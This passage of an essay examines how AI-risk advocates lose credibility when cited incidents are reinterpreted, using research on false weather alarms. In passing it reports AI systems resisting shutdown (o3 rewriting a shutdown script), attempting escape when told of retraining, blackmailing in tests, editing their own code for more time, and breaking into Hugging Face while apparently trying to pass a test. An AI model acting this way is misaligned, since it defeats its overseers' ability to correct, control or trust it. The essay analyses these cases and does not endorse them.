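One answer is to agree beforehand on which events will count, but this can fail. Elmore recalls in her post that AI safety researchers had once agreed to call for a halt if a model deceived its trainers to protect its goals. When an Anthropic experiment produced something like this, they argued about whether it was what they had meant. A law can be more precise. The Kill Switch Act would cover unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage, as well as any sabotage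 of a lawful shutdown order. With a definition like that, officials could act without first agreeing on what the event meant for the future.

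## What is lost when a cited incident is later reinterpreted

A legal definition can settle whether an event counts as an incident, but people may still change their minds about what caused it. When they do, whoever cited the event may lose credibility, making people less likely to heed the next warning. Advocates usually discuss this loss in terms of Aesop's boy who cried wolf, but the fable fits only some failed warnings.

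### Three ways for a warning to fail

Anyone who said in June 2023 that an Air Force drone had attacked its operator in a simulation made a false claim. Most of them believed it, unlike the boy who cried wolf, but they may lose trust as he did, because listeners can't easily tell a mistake from a lie.

A claim about an incident can also be right about what happened but wrong about the cause. OpenAI's o3 did rewrite a shutdown script, but conflicting instructions probably explain much of what looked like a survival instinct. Most reinterpretations are of this kind. They leave part of the warning intact, since an off switch that fails because of unclear instructions still needs fixing.

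The boy in the fable may also truthfully report fresh tracks, and no wolf comes. If he put the chance of an attack at one in ten, about nine in ten such warnings should be followed by no attack. Sometimes nothing happens because people acted on the warning. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and when computers kept working on January 1, 2000, many people decided the fuss had been silly.

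People disagree about what a "false alarm" is. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked 804 Americans to define the term. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them accused forecasters of lying. An honest advocate whose warning doesn't come true may therefore still get a reputation for crying wolf.

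### Ninety-nine false alarms

Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, thinks people worry too much about crying wolf. Losing a flock is much worse than a wasted trip up the hill. If it is 100 times worse, she argues, the villagers should accept up to 99 false alarms to stop one real attack, because 100 trips are no worse than losing the flock. They should therefore want to hear about any wolf with more than a 1% chance of being there. She would like people to score the track records of those who give warnings instead of mocking them whenever a feared event fails to happen.

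Weather forecasters use the same reasoning. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) assume that responding to a warning costs $60 (an hour's work for six villagers at $10 each), while a wolf attack costs $600 (three sheep at $200 each). Since responding costs a tenth of the potential loss, the boy should shout if he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf, even though up to 90% of his warnings might then be false. Roulston and Smith suggest that his mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

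Grace's calculation leaves out the loss of credibility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a disaster does 100. People heed half of all warnings, and each false alarm reduces that share by a twentieth, so the first lowers it to 47.5%. If a real disaster is still to come, a warning about it would have prevented 50 units of harm on average, and now prevents 47.5. The false alarm has therefore added 2.5 units of expected harm to the 1 it caused directly.

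This raises the probability at which a warning is worth giving. If p is the chance that the danger is real, the benefit and the cost are equal when:

0.5 × 100 × p = 1 + 2.5 × (1 − p)

The answer is about 7%, compared with Grace's 1%.

Treating extinction as far more than 100 times worse than a false alarm, as an advocate might, lowers the threshold less than it seems to, because the protection lost through damaged credibility also becomes more valuable. If the disaster is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold in this example falls only to about 5%. It would fall to 0.01% if there were no loss of credibility and everyone heeded the warning. The calculation assumes that a later warning will be needed, and somebody who believes that this is the last chance to prevent a disaster has no reason to save credibility.

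A false alarm may also harm those who act on it more than the person who raised it. It might embarrass an advocate for a week, but a government that halted AI development because of it could lose years of medical and economic progress. The government may therefore reasonably demand stronger evidence than the advocate does, even if they agree about how likely the danger is.

Roulston and Smith also built a model in which fewer people comply as forecasters issue warnings on weaker evidence. When protection costs 1% of the possible loss, the usual advice is to warn at a probability of 1%. In their model, the best threshold can rise to about 30%, and using it can halve the expected cost, if the public is only mildly intolerant of false alarms and forecasters can often be confident. When the public is very intolerant and confident forecasts are rare, a higher threshold saves less than 5%, because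 people act only on near-certain warnings, which forecasters can hardly ever give. Nobody can be nearly certain about an AI catastrophe either, so if the public is that intolerant, advocates would gain little by waiting until they were sure.

### Do people stop listening?

Researchers have run experiments on how much credibility weather warnings lose after false alarms. The clearest is in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023). In it, 2,000 British adults received 500 points in each of ten imaginary seasons. Extreme weather would wipe out the points, and participants saw a forecast before saying how much they would pay for protection. One group's forecasting system gave false alarms in 48% of the first nine seasons, compared with 13% for an accurate system. In the tenth season, everyone got an accurate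 forecast.

Among participants who received a warning that season, those who had lived through many false alarms offered an average of 305 points, and the others offered 330. The difference of about 8% followed roughly three extra false alarms, so each one lowered offers by about 2.5%, half the 5% in the invented example. Points in an online game are a rough substitute for real decisions, but the experiment suggests that false alarms make people a little less responsive without making them ignore warnings altogether.

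Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an earlier experiment in which LeClerc and Joslyn asked people to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Cutting false alarms slightly, from 38 of 56 warnings to 29 of 45, made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions.

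Studies of real disasters disagree about whether false alarms make later warnings less effective. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared more than 20,000 American tornadoes and found 12% to 29% more deaths where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a measure of the typical spread between places). Trainor and colleagues interviewed people by phone within about a month of a tornado or warning. Where the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, but only 11% of the households contacted gave an interview. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false alarms and what its residents did.

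People seem to have little idea how often warnings are false alarms. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are, yet 65% of the people Trainor's team interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. A survey of 997 people in Kyushu, Japan (*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*) found the opposite, and a smaller survey in Chiba (*Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*) found no significant effect.

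Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the performance of a flood early warning system affect casualties*, linked more false alarms to more deaths and injuries across 127 Japanese municipalities in the floods of 2018. However, they had only one false-alarm figure for each of four prefectures, and it came from the same floods. Almost any other difference between the prefectures could explain the result.

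Whether people understand why a warning failed may matter more than how many warnings have failed. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 had prompted evacuations and then come ashore in North Carolina. Anyone could see on a map that the storm had turned, and the study found no clear sign that the unneeded evacuation made people ignore the next order.

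In Carnation, Washington, by contrast, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure went off by mistake eight times in four years. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, one resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore." The siren had signaled a dam failure that hadn't happened, whereas the hurricane forecasters had given an honest warning about a storm that missed. Two cases can't prove that this explains the difference, but it fits the distinction many of Trainor's respondents drew.

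This research offers advocates limited comfort. Most of it concerns honest warnings from one official source about a danger that people know is real, such as tornadoes in Oklahoma. AI warnings come from many groups, opponents publicise those groups' mistakes, and the disaster they describe has never happened. However, losing trust may not make people less willing to act. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, a set of studies from the COVID-19 pandemic, found that people who trusted science more were more willing to protect themselves, but that experimentally changing their trust did not change their intentions.

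### Advocates on crying wolf

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, worried in 2023 that the campaign about extinction had succeeded too early. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. He imagined a 2028 in which AI had brought benefits and some ordinary harms, and the politicians who had talked about extinction looked foolish. They would then be harder to persuade as the real danger approached. He advised advocates to say clearly that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, and to avoid needlessly antagonising researchers who focused on present harms, because those researchers might soon seem to have been right.

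Some readers replied that AI would be so impressive by then that nobody would laugh at the warnings. Others thought useful, apparently harmless products would make the warnings look sillier. By late 2026 the first reply looked stronger. Agents had broken into real companies and the heads of leading developers were calling for caution, so a politician who had warned about AI in 2023 had little reason to be embarrassed.

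In early 2025 another advocate checked whether the movement had already raised false alarms. The journalist Kevin Roose had said that people were discounting the warnings because companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end. The advocate asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. The search was limited, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them probably shared the advocate's views.

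Some proposals had aged badly. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, recommended strict controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, a level that some publicly available models had already passed. Opponents can easily present a call for precautions as a prediction of doom, though it isn't one. The advocate also named a condition for failure, which few others have done, saying that the charge of crying wolf will be fair if no AI capable of overpowering humanity appears within about ten years.

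The advocate wanted warnings to emphasise uncertainty. One commenter objected that politicians rarely act urgently on hedged statements, and that overconfidence damages credibility mainly with technical experts. The commenter put the chance of doom at about 90% and was willing to look foolish in the other 10% of cases. Heavy hedging would also be misleading from someone who sincerely believes that.

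Another argument in the comments concerned an experiment in which researchers told Claude that it would be retrained to behave worse, and Claude sometimes tried to escape. The account AISafetyMemes posted about the result without describing the set-up, which one of the researchers thought implied that Claude had tried to escape in real use. A defender replied that every summary leaves something out, and that if John tried to kill Sally while drunk, it is fair to say that John tried to kill Sally. A critic answered that it would not be fair if the speaker had secretly drugged John first. The critic has the better argument, because readers need to know about the drug to judge how dangerous John normally is.

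Yudkowsky and Soares fear that alarms about AI lose their force even when nobody exaggerates, a problem they describe in *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most easily alarmed person raises each concern about AI too early, and others correctly dismiss it because the technology is still weak. When the technology improves, people remember the concern as foolish and dismiss it again.

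This is plausible, but Lemoine's case only partly fits. The supplement quotes Anthropic's instructions to Claude Opus 4, which told the model to treat its own consciousness as an open question. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as suppressing the claim instead of investigating it. Still, a leading developer was treating the question as unsettled after Lemoine had been ridiculed over it, so his early alarm hadn't ended discussion of the subject. The Hugging Face breach is a harder case for Yudkowsky and Soares, because years of overexcited stories about rogue AI did not stop senators from holding a hearing on it.

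The effect, if it is real, also gives advocates a reason to be choosy about which incidents they cite. The supplement lists warning signs that the world ignored, including Bing's threats and a Sakana AI research agent that tried to edit its own code to get more time. But it also notes that nobody knows whether such systems were really thinking deceptively or acting out a role. Presenting doubtful cases like these as proof can raise an alarm too early.

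### Did old retractions hurt the warnings of July 2026?

The Hugging Face breach offers a rough test of how much credibility is lost when an earlier incident is reinterpreted. By July 2026, anyone who wanted to dismiss a new story about dangerous AI could point to the drone that never flew and to the people behind Moltbook's most famous posts. The best-known objections to the breach story relied on neither. Marcus Hutchins complained about publicity, Cal Newport about sloppy engineering, and Kate Klonick about criti-hype, and all three objections would have made just as much sense if the earlier stories had been true.

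Gary Marcus came closest to a "cry wolf" argument with his charge of "scare, hype, release". His first example was GPT-2. OpenAI delayed its full release because of concerns about misuse such as disinformation, and critics have mocked that decision ever since. But Marcus was criticising companies that sell AI, not nonprofits that campaign against it, and he still took the breach seriously. David Sacks used the design of the blackmail tests against Anthropic, but he had accused the company of fear-mongering months earlier, so the tests probably did little to reduce his trust in it.

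Public concern also held steady or grew on most measures between 2023 and 2026. This is evidence against a large loss of credibility but is compatible with a small one, since concern might have grown faster without the retractions. People who have stopped listening also seldom explain why in public. A better test would be to show half of a group the evidence about Moltbook, then show everyone a report of the breach and ask whether the government should act.

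A simpler reason why old mistakes may have mattered little is that both companies had confirmed the breach, so nobody had to take an advocate's word that it happened. Reputation matters more for claims that listeners can't check, such as what a superintelligence would do. Getting an incident wrong may therefore hurt an advocate more when arguing about the future than when reporting the next incident.

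### Keeping the cost down

The most useful precaution when citing an incident is to say how sure one is of its cause. Anyone who had repeated OpenAI's first account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face had to revise it after METR's report. They would not have needed to if they had said only that the agents seemed to be trying to pass a test and that investigators had yet to establish why they broke in.

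Weather research supports this approach. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, adding a probability to the forecast improved compliance and decision quality. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that people still responded to the stated probability after many false alarms. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* argues that compliance suffers most when people hear an alert as a yes-or-no prediction, and recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk. It cites the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe, which people later considered justified even though the feared eruption never came.

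Advocates can admit doubt about an incident's cause without weakening their demand for action. For example, they can insist that companies should have to report break-ins while saying that nobody yet knows why an agent broke in. The commenter who feared that hedging would remove the urgency was mostly discussing how confident to sound about doom, which is a harder choice because listeners may treat a stated 10% risk as small.

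Describing the test takes even less effort, since one sentence can cover even the blackmail scenario. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism and build trust in the message and its source. But disclosure helps only if the advocate knows how the event came about, and during Moltbook's first days hardly anyone outside the platform knew which posts humans had written.

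When a story turns out to be wrong, advocates can still correct it where its original readers will see the correction. The Royal Aeronautical Society added its notice to its own report of the drone talk, so people who followed old links would find it. A clarification in the comments, like the one under PauseAI's post about Moltbook, reaches far fewer people. Corrections from advocates themselves can also help. When Harlan Stewart of MIRI traced the viral Moltbook screenshots, he gave sceptics a reason to believe that some advocates check stories that suit them. But a correction also gives opponents something to quote, and it can't reach everyone who shared the original.

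Better checking would prevent more of the damage than any of these. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019), a mathematical model of an authority that orders evacuations, concludes that the best way to restore lost compliance is to detect real threats more accurately. Requiring more resources to issue a warning also makes it more credible, but wastes those resources. Advocates seldom investigate incidents themselves, but they can wait for someone else to do so. The drone story was discredited within about a day of going viral. Someone warning about an attack still in progress can't wait, but an advocate asking for a law that will take months to pass can usually wait a few days before citing the latest incident.
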